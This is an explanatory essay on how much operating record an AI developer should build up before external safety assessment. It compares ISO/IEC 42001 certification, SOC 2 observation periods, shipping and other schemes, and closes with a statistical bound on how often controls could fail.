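# How much operating history an AI developer should show before an external safety assessment

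## What an external assessor examines and what counts as a track record

Companies that build advanced AI models write safety procedures that set out which dangerous abilities staff test for, what safeguards they add when they find one, and who may approve a release. Large developers publish the main rules as a safety framework, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* or OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

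In an external assessment, a body independent of the developer examines such procedures or the models. Users, insurers, investors and governments have an interest in one because much of the relevant evidence is confidential and the developer has commercial reasons to judge itself leniently. Besides the written rules, many assessors will ask for an operating record, meaning dated evidence that people at the company have followed the rules in practice, such as logs, minutes, release decisions and audit reports. People disagree about how much of that record should exist before the assessment, and the answer depends first on what the assessor is trying to find out.

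### Four kinds of external assessment

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as a broad term that covers evaluation, which is measuring or analysing the properties of a model or an organisation, and verification, which is confirming that a specific claim is true. The paper uses "audit" for a systematic assessment in which a qualified party works from evidence about an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. In practice, a developer may face four kinds of assessment, which lead to quite different conclusions.

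Certification applies to a management system, which is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to control something such as information security or AI risk. The certifier compares the system with a published standard and issues a certificate if it conforms. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. OpenAI cites it as an influence on its approach, and holds a certificate for the older ISO 27001, which covers information security. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has a recognised way of managing risk, but it isn't direct evidence of how any particular model behaves.

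An accountant's report on controls goes into more detail. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches a failure, such as a rule that two people must approve access to a model's weights (the numbers that hold what the model has learned). The common American form is the SOC 2 report. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), management writes a description of its system and asserts that the controls in it are sound, and a certified public accountant then gives an opinion on both the description and the controls. Management also chooses which of five subjects the report covers: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Because the danger of a model's abilities is not among them, OpenAI's SOC 2 audits support its security and privacy programme but are not a check on its release decisions.

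Other assessors test the model itself. METR, an independent research organisation, measures dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research looks for deception. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on its member developers' practices, divides such work into checking the developer's own evaluations, applying the assessor's own methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The assessors' conclusions apply only to the version of the model they tested, under the conditions of the test. Some reviewers examine a written argument about a model's risk instead of running tests, as METR (2026) did with the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

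In an audit of legal compliance, the auditor judges whether the developer has done what a statute requires, which may include following the developer's own published framework. Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo such an audit every year from 2028, with a judgement on "substantial compliance" and on internal controls, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

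Few bodies can do all four. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against a stated set of controls but have not yet added expertise in frontier models to that method. The evaluation labs have that expertise but do not issue compliance opinions.

The four also differ in how much history they need. A tester can examine a model on the day it finishes training, even if the company opened last month. An accountant can report that a control worked throughout a period only after the period ends. The history a legal auditor needs depends largely on how the duty is worded. A copy of the framework is enough to prove that the developer published one, but the auditor needs evidence of past conduct to prove that the developer complied with it.

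So far, AI developers have mostly bought model tests and security certificates from outside assessors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that outside assurance also covered company-wide governance or compliance with developers' safety frameworks.

### Internal audit and management review

Much of an operating record comes from the developer's checks on itself. Internal auditors examine whether a company's procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them, and they report to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work they examine. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued for such a function but acknowledged that it adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can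 recognise ineffective practices. A company may hire an outside firm to do this work, as Gomez and colleagues explain, but the audit is still internal because the firm works for the developer and its board.

If a framework requires tests for biological-weapons assistance before every launch, an internal auditor would take the list of the year's launches from the deployment system, find the dated test results for each, and check that the tests were finished before the launch and run on the version launched. If one launch out of four went ahead with the tests unfinished, she would report that to the board as a finding, with a remedy, the person responsible for it and a due date, and later check whether the remedy had been carried out.

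Anthropic published something close to this in October 2024, when it reviewed the first year of its framework. It found that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. It did not attribute the review to an independent audit team, so the review is probably better called a self-assessment, but the method is much the same, comparing dated requirements with dated events.

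In a management review, top executives consider audit findings, incidents and changes since the last review, then decide what the company must do differently. OpenAI has committed to a similar process. At least once every 12 months, it will assess whether its framework is still adequate, taking into account changes in model capabilities, new safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. If it finds that it has departed from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it will write and carry out a remediation plan. Material updates to the framework go to a board committee. For an outside assessor, the useful product of these reviews is the written record, especially minutes that list an audit finding alongside the decision made about it.

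### Design and operation

A simple control would bar a developer from releasing a model until a named person signs the risk report. Real procedures are more complicated. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each risk report, which then goes to the board, but the reports appear every three to six months rather than with each release.

A design assessment is a judgement, made at one date, that the control is suitable as written. The assessor looks for gaps in the rule, such as whether "ship" includes letting the company's own researchers use the model, whether the signatory can refuse without risk to her job, who signs when she is on leave, and whether the software blocks an engineer from starting a release without a signature. Accountants have a standard form for this judgement, the SOC 2 Type 1 report. The accountant must also be satisfied that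 the description matches what exists, and might, for instance, watch the software refuse an unsigned release. One refusal on the day of the visit is not evidence that the control worked at other times.

A control operates effectively if it works as intended throughout a stated period. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers this as well as the judgement on design, and describes the accountant's tests and their results. According to the Journal of Accountancy, suitably designed controls can meet the criteria if they operate effectively, and controls that operate effectively do meet them.

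To check the sign-off rule, the assessor would choose an observation period, say January to June, and list every release in it from the deployment logs. The list must not come from the file of signed reports, which would omit any release that skipped the signature. She would then compare the time of each signature with the time of the release, and check that the right person signed the final version of the report. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a similar check in information security, in which auditors sample former employees and confirm that the company revoked their access.

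Sampling suits that case because people leave often, but model releases are rarer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major release roughly every 110 days, so the sign-off rule applies about three times in a year, and once or twice in six months. Even if all three releases in a year were signed off, that would be limited evidence that the developer reliably follows the rule. It is also hard to tell from a signature whether the signatory reviewed the release carefully, which is presumably why Gomez and colleagues suggest searching for documented cases in which the framework halted or materially changed a release.

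A company's practice can fall far short of the controls it has designed. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, which had risk registers and incident policies on paper in 2017 but left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers then exploited.

### What an operating record contains

Gomez and colleagues list the evidence that an auditor would want from a frontier developer and give an example test for most items. The table is based mainly on their list and also shows whether each item concerns the organisation or a model in use.

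| Evidence | Concerns | What an assessor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the board and risk committee | Organisation | Whether a release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent |
| Release decisions, next to the stated risk limits | Organisation | Whether any decision breached a limit or relied on an exception |
| Internal audit reports and follow-up | Organisation | Whether managers fixed what the auditors found |
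| Change logs for training code | Organisation | Whether anyone made undocumented or unauthorised changes |
| Stored model versions | Organisation | Whether the version that passed the tests is the version on sale |
| Reports of adversarial testing before release | Organisation | Whether the fixes dealt with root causes or only with particular prompts |
| Usage and security logs | Model in use | How attackers behaved, and whether the safeguards stopped them |
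| Incident reports | Both | What went wrong, and whether the developer changed the model, the controls or the rules afterwards |

A developer's record as an organisation and the record of its model in use build up separately. A developer with five years of minutes and audits has no usage record for a model it launches today, and a year of serving millions of people without a serious incident is no evidence that anyone signed the model's risk report. Incident reports belong to both records because they cover the harm, which reflects on the model and its safeguards, and the speed and quality of the company's response. A developer that claims a good track record could mean either one, so it is worth asking which.

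Neither record is likely to be complete. In an illustrative audit finding from Gomez and colleagues, routine deletion had removed the conversations surrounding logged incidents before the investigation began. An external assessor may also not see all the evidence that exists. Gomez and colleagues report that an earlier METR review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report relied mainly on responses to a set of detailed assumptions, and that METR directly inspected little of the underlying sensitive evidence.

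### The problem of timing

This evidence takes time to build up, and the models, safeguards and procedures change in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, followed by those about access controls and monitoring, and then those about who holds the power to decide. But the rules for deciding change too. Anthropic introduced a complete rewrite of its framework, version 3.0, in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by late May. Several of the later edits were small, but an assessor with an observation period from January to June would first have to establish whether the sign-off rule stayed the same throughout. If a short record holds too few events to support any conclusion, extending it may leave the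 assessor with evidence largely about models the company has since replaced.

Proposals differ on how much operating history a developer should show first. One approach, used in ISO/IEC 42001 certification, is that a developer should complete a full cycle of internal audit and management review before anyone certifies it. Another is that an assessor should see the controls working over a fixed number of months, as accountants do for a Type 2 report. A third is to begin at once with little or no record, as the Illinois law and the White House accord on AI safety in effect do. The accord's signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the same date, 31 December 2026, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. Others, including Brundage and colleagues, would have assessors monitor continuously and revisit their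 conclusions whenever something important changes, so that less depends on any one qualifying period.

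## The view that a full cycle of internal audit and management review must come first

Certifiers usually spend only days with a client in any year, and their certificates last for three years. Between visits, the client's own staff are mostly responsible for noticing when people stop following a procedure. Defenders of management-system certification therefore care most about whether an organisation can find and correct its own faults, and they argue that a certifier cannot judge this until the organisation has done so at least once. If a developer has good written rules but has never audited itself, the certifier has no evidence of this ability to examine.

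The argument is somewhat stronger for AI developers because they replace their models several times a year. No certifier could recheck every model, but a company that caught a skipped test before its last launch has a fair chance of catching another before its next launch.

Organisations also seem to find self-checking hard. In 2018 the certifier Perry Johnson Registrars (2021) reviewed its data to find where clients most often fell short of ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. Management review came first and internal audit second, ahead of quality objectives and equipment calibration. This suggests the requirement is more than a formality, although auditors may also cite these areas often because missing minutes are easy to spot.

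### What the developer must do for itself

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, as the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains. Clause 9.2 covers internal audit and clause 9.3 covers management review.

Grant Thornton's *Internal audit for the companies certified by ISO* gives the common wording of the audit clause. The organisation must audit itself "at planned intervals" to check whether its system meets its own requirements and those of the standard, and whether staff have implemented and maintained it. A developer could fail on any of these points. Staff might not have run a test that its framework requires, or they might follow the framework faithfully even though it omits something the standard requires.

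Top management must also review the system at planned intervals. Under ISO 9001, the organisation chooses those intervals, as Perry Johnson Registrars note. Certifiers face tighter rules. They must normally audit their own operations at least every 12 months and hold a management review at least once a year.

A developer cannot hire its certifier to do the internal audit. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the rules for certifiers of every kind of management system, this is a serious threat to impartiality, and a certifier that has provided internal audits must wait at least two years before certifying the same system. The stricter ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for certifiers of AI management systems, bars the certifier from doing any internal audit for the client, whatever it is called, and gives no time limit. According to the website ISO27001security, a similar bar in information security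 could amount to a permanent exclusion because it gives no period. A young developer with no audit staff will therefore probably need to pay two outside firms.

### The two-stage audit

*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist for certifiers from the Indian accreditation board NABCB, reproduces much of the text of both sets of rules but leaves out the objectives of stage 1. Those appear in Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017), Malaysia's identical edition of the international standard.

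In stage 1, the certifier checks whether the client is ready for stage 2. It reads the documents, talks to staff and settles the scope. One objective is to "evaluate if the internal audits and management reviews are being planned and performed" and to establish that the client has put enough of the system into practice to proceed. The certifier then tells the client about any weakness that could count as a fault at stage 2, and may postpone or cancel that stage.

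For AI management systems, the certifier must also understand how the client has designed its system around its risk assessment and AI policy. It must write a stage 1 report and review it before deciding whether to proceed. Before the audit begins, it must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential records, such as source code, raw data or information on how well controls work. If the certifier cannot audit the system adequately without those records, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. This could be the hardest condition for a frontier developer to meet, because its most important evidence is often its most secret.

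At stage 2 the certifier evaluates whether the system works in practice and is effective. The visit must include performance against objectives, control of day-to-day operations, internal auditing and management review. ISO/IEC 42006, as reproduced by NABCB, adds the aim of confirming that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". If a developer's safety framework falls within the scope, the certifier should therefore check the company's own commitments as well as the general requirements of the standard.

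Auditors gather this evidence by sampling, through interviews, observation and records. They must tell the client that a sample leaves some uncertainty. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. Before that decision, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major fault, but for a minor one it need only accept the client's plan to correct it.

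### What happens after the certificate

The certifier must carry out the first surveillance audit within 12 months of the certification decision, and at least one in every calendar year except a renewal year. Each audit covers the client's internal audits and management review again, along with complaints, changes and what the client did about earlier faults. For renewal in the third year, the certifier considers how the system performed over the whole cycle.

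A certifier working this way accepts a short record at first and sees a longer one at each later visit. The approach is weakest in the first year, when customers may rely on a certificate based on a single round of self-checking.

Certified clients must also report, without delay, anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in Standards Malaysia's edition include changes in ownership, key managers or technical staff, and scope, and major changes to the management system and its processes, but not a new model. A developer that trained a far more capable model but kept the same procedures could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, unless the model made those procedures inadequate. If the certifier learns of a change, it may audit at short notice or unannounced.

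### Which AI developers hold the certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025 and called itself one of the first frontier labs to obtain one. Schellman, a certifier accredited by the American board ANAB, issued it. Anthropic gave the scope as "our AI management system". Its support pages list the certificate under commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. OpenAI mentions the standard as an influence, which is not the same as claiming to be certified.

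Other companies define the scope by product. Salesforce obtained a certificate for Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI, and told customers that auditors had validated how its AI is built. A reader could easily mistake that for approval of the products. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and the general rules forbid clients from putting the certification mark on a product.

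Anthropic's certificate therefore covers how the company manages AI risk. It does not mean that any Claude model passed a test for dangerous abilities or that the company was right to release one. The AIQI Consortium makes a similar distinction between ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns an organisation's practices, and laws such as the EU AI Act, which concern individual systems. It adds that no widely adopted standard fully addresses how to keep a model's performance consistent when a developer retrains it.

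It also matters which part of the company the certifier looked at. According to the consortium, a single department can count as the organisation. ISO/IEC 42006 limits how far a developer can exploit this by requiring the certifier to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If another team trains the model, the risk assessment has to cover that team's dealings with the certified department. Anthropic said its certificate built on existing work, including its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which leaves it unclear whether Schellman audited the policy itself.

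Schellman also did this work before ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the AI-specific rules for certifiers, in July 2025. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* now lists that standard among the requirements for certifiers, so later audits of Anthropic should be more demanding. If the certification decision came shortly before the announcement, the first surveillance audit was due by about January 2026 and renewal is due by about January 2028. Anthropic completely rewrote its framework between those dates, in February 2026. If the framework is in scope, Anthropic presumably had to report the rewrite as a major change.

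The new rules do not guarantee that a certifier can judge frontier work. An auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, but only one year related to AI systems. An auditor with that experience can probably tell whether a developer held its planned management review, but may not be able to tell whether the participants understood the results of a test for biological-weapons assistance.

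### Internal audit at frontier developers since 2023

Schuett argued in 2023 that frontier developers needed an internal audit function, and judged that they did not seem to follow best practice in managing risk. He cited research from other industries that links internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. This suggests that internal audit helps, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors.

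He meant a dedicated function that reports to the board, which ISO certification does not require. A developer could meet clause 9.2 by hiring a competent, impartial consultant for two weeks a year and giving her report to management.

Developers have since taken several steps in this direction. Anthropic reviewed its own framework in 2024, and OpenAI committed to yearly reassessments. Anthropic's certificate also implies that by January 2025 someone had audited its AI management system on its behalf and top management had reviewed it. The internal teams promised in the White House accord come closest to what Schuett proposed, but a team that reports to the head of research would lack the independence he thought essential.

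### Whether the rules set a number of months

None of the time limits in the certification rules is a minimum period of operation before the audit. They all govern who may audit or what happens after the audit. Besides the limits of 12 months, two years and three years already mentioned, a certifier must repeat stage 2 if it cannot verify within six months after that stage that the client has corrected a major fault.

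The first edition of ISO/IEC 27006, which covers certification for information security, noted that the general rules mention no specific period in which a client must have completed at least one full internal audit and one management review, and added that the certifier "may specify such a period" (ISO, 2007). Either way, the certifier could grant a certificate only with sufficient evidence that the client had put its arrangements for audits and reviews into practice, and that they were effective and would continue.

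The *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)* (2025) from HKAS, the Hong Kong accreditor, shows that the current edition keeps that last condition under the heading "Review periods". CQI and IRCA's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* describes the requirements on audits and reviews as largely unchanged. The current edition still does not specify a number of months.

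ISO/IEC 42006 appears to have no equivalent clause, since neither its table of contents nor NABCB's checklist has a heading on review periods. A certifier of AI management systems must therefore rely mainly on the general rules. These require audits and reviews to be "planned and performed" by stage 1 and open to examination at stage 2. Even the requirement for one full cycle depends partly on interpretation, because an audit under way at stage 1 is arguably "being performed".

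Applicants often hear that they need about three months of records. This is a customary figure that a certifier may adopt as policy, and it is sensible because three months is about long enough to run a system, audit it and hold a review. But no rule sets a minimum period, so a certifier could accept less. The Irish certifier NSAI tells applicants to operate their AI systems under the new procedures and monitor performance and incidents before they ask for a quotation, but does not specify a minimum period.

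A certifier's custom can also be stricter than the rule without requiring a set number of months. The certifier Brand Compliance wants the internal audit and management review fully completed before stage 1. IAS (2021), which accredits certifiers, explicitly requires them to have completed at least one internal audit and one management review, and to have at least one certified customer in each field for which they seek accreditation. The customer requirement ensures that the certifier has done some real work for auditors to check. ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not similarly require a developer to have released a model.

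### From first operation to certificate

The following timeline is for an imaginary developer that starts from nothing and releases a major model roughly every 110 days, the rate Gomez and colleagues cite.

| Date | Event | Record available by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Staff begin to work under the new procedures | Written rules |
| 15 March | First model release | One release decision |
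| 3–14 May | An outside firm carries out the internal audit and finds that staff closed two incident reports without looking for the cause | Three months of logs, one audit report |
| 27 May | Top management reviews the finding and orders a remedy by 30 June | Minutes with one decision |
| 14–15 June | Stage 1 | One full cycle, with the remedy unfinished |
| 5 July | Second model release | Two release decisions |
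| 26–30 July | Stage 2, which turns up one minor fault | Six months of logs, one finished remedy |
| 27 August | The certifier accepts a plan for the minor fault and issues the certificate | The same, plus the certifier's report |
| By 27 August 2028 | First surveillance audit | About three more releases |
| By 26 August 2030 | Renewal | More than three years of audits and reviews |

The developer has its certificate after almost seven months. Its own first cycle took just under four months, and the certifier's two visits, the gap between them and the decision took the rest. A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could move faster, because it will have much of the audit and review process in place.

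The company has six months of logs, but the internal auditors saw only one release and the certifier saw two. The company has also corrected only one fault that it found itself. The remedy was complete by stage 2 but had been in use for less than a month, so it would be hard to tell whether staff had changed how they handle incidents. The surveillance audit is the certifier's first chance to check this properly.

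### Whether a developer can compress the cycle

A developer could formally complete a full cycle much faster, by holding the internal audit in the third week and the management review in the fourth. Stage 1 could follow in the sixth week and stage 2 in the eighth. The internal auditors would have about two weeks of logs to examine, and no release. The only release before stage 2 would be a week old by then, and no internal auditor would have examined it.

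The AIQI Consortium thinks a newly formed organisation may be able to obtain certification earlier still, "even if the business is not yet fully operational", provided it has evidence that suitable procedures, policies and governance are in place. If certifiers applied this advice leniently, the audit and review cycle would do little to distinguish developers that follow their rules from those that have only written them.

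Defenders of certification reply that the certifier makes its own checks instead of taking the internal audit on trust. At stage 2 it samples what people have done. It can ask an engineer how she would report an incident, watch her do it, and compare her answer with the log. The 2007 rules for information security also recommend that the audit report cover how far the certifier can rely on the client's own audits and reviews. If a three-week-old company's report on itself found no problems, the auditor should ask whether the system was that good or the company's review was not thorough.

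This reply works well for frequent events, such as grants of access, but badly for release decisions, because a company might make one or none in eight weeks. If it makes none, the certifier has only a design assessment and no evidence of what the company does when a test result is late and a launch date is close.

A cautious certifier could refuse to certify on such a thin record. In information security it would have firm grounds for refusing, because it needs evidence that audits and reviews are effective and will continue. For AI it would have to base the refusal on the general requirement to evaluate effectiveness. Either way the certifier must use its judgement, and the developer pays the certifier and could replace it with a more lenient one. Accreditors reduce this risk by checking certifiers' procedures, but they do not remove it.

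Surveillance comes too late to fully solve the problem. The developer in the timeline would launch about three major models between receiving its certificate and the certifier's first return visit. If its sign-off rule failed under pressure, the certifier might not find out until all three were in use.

Still, the objection is mainly to a cycle with nothing in it, and a certifier could answer most of it without setting a fixed period of the kind accountants use. It could require that the first internal audit cover at least one finished release, and that someone check before stage 2 that a remedy ordered by top management has worked. For the imaginary developer above, the earliest worthwhile stage 2 would then probably come three to six months after the start, depending on when the first release came out.

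## The view that controls must be seen working over a fixed period

A developer in a hurry can fit an internal audit, a management review and both of the certifier's visits into eight weeks. A rule that every control must run for three months before anyone tests it would prevent this. The developer could not shorten the three months by spending more money or working overtime, and its staff would have to keep producing approvals, tickets and logs throughout.

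People who favour a minimum period worry partly that developers could fake the evidence. Two people can write an audit report and a set of minutes in an afternoon, but to fake six months of access reviews they would have to invent entries in several computer systems that add timestamps automatically, and keep those entries consistent. A longer period also shows how the controls work under more conditions. During a quiet fortnight, the person who signs off releases is probably at work and nobody is behind schedule. Over six months she will take leave, a colleague may resign and a launch date may slip, and an assessor learns most from what staff did at those times.

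### How long accountants watch

Unlike a Type 1 report, a SOC 2 Type 2 report needs an observation period. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for these reports, has no six-month minimum, though some audit firms give one, including KirkpatrickPrice in *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*. The AICPA suggests six months or more, according to Schneider Downs' *What Should You Consider When Determining SOC Report Testing Period*, because readers may not learn much from a shorter report. Schneider Downs also says in *What are a few of the most common misconceptions about SOC 2* that a one-month report is possible in theory. The firm doubts that one month, or even two, could support the "reasonable assurance" an accountant has to give, but it will allow three.

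The six-month figure may well come from SOC 1, a different kind of report that covers controls affecting the financial statements of a company's customers. The customers' auditors rely on it. Linford & Company's *What Period Is Covered In A Type II SOC Examination?* quotes the AICPA's SOC 1 guide, which says that the period covered typically needs to overlap the customer's audit period by at least six months. That rule makes sense for annual accounts, but it has little to do with how much evidence is needed to show that a control is reliable. KLR's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* notes that SOC 2 has no definite period, but recommends six months because readers have questioned the legitimacy of shorter reports.

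Companies often start with a short period and lengthen it later. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Should the Scope Period Be for My SOC 2 Type 2*, many first-time clients need a report for a new contract and choose three months, with a twelve-month report expected to follow. Accountants tested the controls of ATPI, a travel company, from December 2024 to February 2025 (ATPI, *Type 2 SOC 2*, 2025). ANS Group, a provider of managed computing services, used a six-month period in its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2023) and a twelve-month period in its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025).

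Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic's AI management system, says that most organisations choose a twelve-month observation period. Its *How to Determine Your SOC Reporting Period & Report Validity* (2024) gives a likely reason. If a company tests its disaster recovery plan every March and picks an observation period from July to December, its accountant has no test to examine. Last March's result does not count as evidence about the current period, so the accountant may be unable to give a clean opinion on recovery.

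A frontier developer could easily run into the same problem with release sign-offs if a three-month period like ATPI's fell entirely between two releases.

### Schemes that set a minimum

HITRUST, which runs a security certification used mainly in American health care, has the strictest wording. Under its *Testing Requirements*, a control must have operated in its current state for 90 consecutive days before an assessor may test it as implemented, and a policy or written procedure must have been in place for 60. HITRUST (2021) had cut the period for policies from 90 days to 60, partly to direct more attention to what organisations do in practice. If a company repaired a control 80 days ago, the assessor scores it as it stood before the repair.

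Each repair therefore restarts the 90-day period, which would be awkward for AI developers. If each of Anthropic's edits to its framework in the spring of 2026 had changed the same control, that control might never have reached 90 days. The rule could also tempt a company to leave a known weakness unfixed until the assessor had gone. HITRUST makes one useful exception. A new client can rely on an outside supplier's control at once if the supplier has already run it for other customers for 90 days. A similar exception could help a young AI developer that rents its security monitoring from an established provider.

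Shipping has a three-month rule. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, made its International Safety Management Code compulsory in 1998, after accident investigations in the 1980s found major errors by management. A shipping company needs a document of compliance, and each ship needs a safety management certificate. IMO's *2023 Guidelines on Implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2023) ask for objective evidence that the safety system has worked for at least three months, ashore and on board at least one ship of each type the company operates. The evidence must include records from the company's internal audit, so IMO combines a minimum period with the completed audit that auditors look for in ISO's two-stage certification.

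Classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships, carry out many of these audits for governments. Their international association, IACS, sets the rules in *Procedural Requirements for ISM Code Certification* (2020), which lets auditors make the first full inspection of a ship only under normal operating conditions, and not in dry dock. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be a visit during a release.

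Car manufacturers want more history from the factories that supply them. According to the certifier TÜV Rheinland, a new production site that lacks twelve months of performance data can get a letter of conformance instead of a certificate under IATF 16949, the automotive industry's quality standard. Twelve months is easier to justify for a factory than for an AI developer, because a factory that makes thousands of parts a day soon has plenty of data on defects and late deliveries.

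| Scheme | Record before full recognition | What a newcomer can get |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | No fixed minimum; usually 3 to 12 months | A Type 1 report |
| HITRUST | 90 days for controls, 60 for policies | No credit for a shorter wait |
| ISM Code | 3 months, with an internal audit | Interim certificates |
| IATF 16949 | 12 months of performance data | A letter of conformance |

The figures differ by a factor of six and look more like conventions than results of any study of how often controls fail. Shipowners seem content with their three-month period. IMO is revising its guidelines and aims to finish in 2028. In *Proposals to improve the implementation of the ISM Code by Administrations* (2026), the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), which represents over 80% of the world's merchant tonnage, asks for more time to complete internal audits and correct faults, but does not ask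 IMO to shorten the three months of operation.

### Whether months of records are hard to stage

Evidence from shipping also counts against the argument about staging. Ships keep records of when each crew member works and rests. A World Maritime University study found that crews on undermanned ships commonly alter these records and that inspectors rarely check their accuracy, according to Lloyd's List's *'Systemic failures' of safe manning rules drive seafarers to falsify work*. The summary in ITF Seafarers' Trust's *Culture of Adjustment* concludes that governments' surveys and audits are ineffective at verifying anything beyond the paperwork. These records accumulate for as long as a ship is in service, but the long period did not prevent falsification because altering the records had become routine.

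SOC 2 may have a similar problem. In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous group of former customers, accused the compliance software start-up Delve of supplying clients with evidence of tests and board meetings that never happened. The group published the accusation in *Delve*, a post based on leaked documents. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *SOC 2 Broken, Delve Scandal Shows*, the group found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, a consultancy's blog post, adds that all 259 of the Type 2 reports stated that there were no security incidents during the observation period.

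Delve disputes the accusations and says the reports look alike because the industry uses standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could explain identical wording, and many small companies do go six months without an incident, but templates would not explain evidence of a meeting that nobody held. Members of the AICPA's working group on SOC 2 raised broader complaints about template reports and vendors who promise compliance within weeks or even hours in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026.

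A long record is therefore hard to stage only if some of its dates come from sources the company cannot easily edit. A developer can backdate a memo approving a release, but it cannot easily change the date customers first used the model or the cloud provider's bill for running the safety tests. An assessor who checks the memo against these outside dates gets real value from a six-month period. If she reads only what the company prepared for her, she may learn little more from six months of records than from one month.

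### Malta's two audits

Malta applied the accountants' distinction to AI systems themselves. Its Digital Innovation Authority adopted a certification scheme in 2019, which Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) described in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Ellul and McCarthy, who were the authority's chairperson and chief executive, believed it was the first national scheme of its kind. The scheme was voluntary unless another regulator, such as the one for finance or transport, made it compulsory in its field.

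An applicant first wrote a "blueprint" that set out what the system did, its limits and how the company managed its risks. In a Type 1 audit, independent auditors approved by the authority reviewed the code and checked that it matched the blueprint. This audit required no record of live use. A later Type 2 audit used live data and operations to check that the earlier assurances still held throughout the audit period. The certificate had to be renewed every two years, and any material change to the system required another audit.

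The scheme also required each system to have a "forensic node", a secure store that recorded inputs and outputs in real time, so that the second audit would have something to examine. The record therefore began on the first day of use, in a form chosen with auditors in mind, and did not depend on staff remembering to write things down. The forensic node is probably the part of the scheme most worth copying.

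The first audit would work less well for today's frontier models. A code review can show that a program does what its designers intended, but a large model's abilities come mostly from training. Ellul and colleagues themselves wrote that, for many learning systems, one can understand the code and still not know what the system has learned. Without a live record, an assessor of a frontier model would have to rely on tests of its behaviour.

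### Counting occasions instead of months

Six months of records can contain thousands of decisions or none, so an assessor should ask how many times a control had to work.

Suppose that staff fail to follow a control on a fraction p of occasions, and that what happens on one occasion does not affect the next. The chance that they follow it n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. An assessor who has seen n occasions and no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean run became a one-in-twenty event. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

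p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It is about 39% after 6 clean occasions and 22% after 12, and it takes 59 to bring it down to 5%. For larger numbers, dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer.

The table applies the formula to four controls at an imaginary developer. It assumes a perfect record and the most favourable reasonable count, which gives two major releases in six months.

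| Control | Bound after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly check of monitoring alerts | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| Monthly review of access to model weights | 63% | 39% | 22% |
| Sign-off of major releases, every 110 days or so | 95% | 78% | 63% |
| Emergency withdrawal of a model, never needed | No bound | No bound | No bound |

An assessor can learn more about a weekly check from three months of records than about release sign-off from three years of releases. If she sees only three releases in a year, all properly signed, she cannot rule out that staff would skip the signature 63% of the time, though the record doesn't show that they would. Even if staff skipped the signature on three releases in every ten, every release would be signed in about one year out of three. At the usual pace, a developer would need almost 18 years to make 59 major releases.

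The bound leaves out everything else the assessor knows, which is a great deal for some controls. If the deployment software blocks any release without a signature, it should behave the same way each time until someone changes it. A few attempts to bypass the block, together with the software's change log, may be better evidence than several years of signatures. A developer with a short history therefore has good reason to automate the controls it can.

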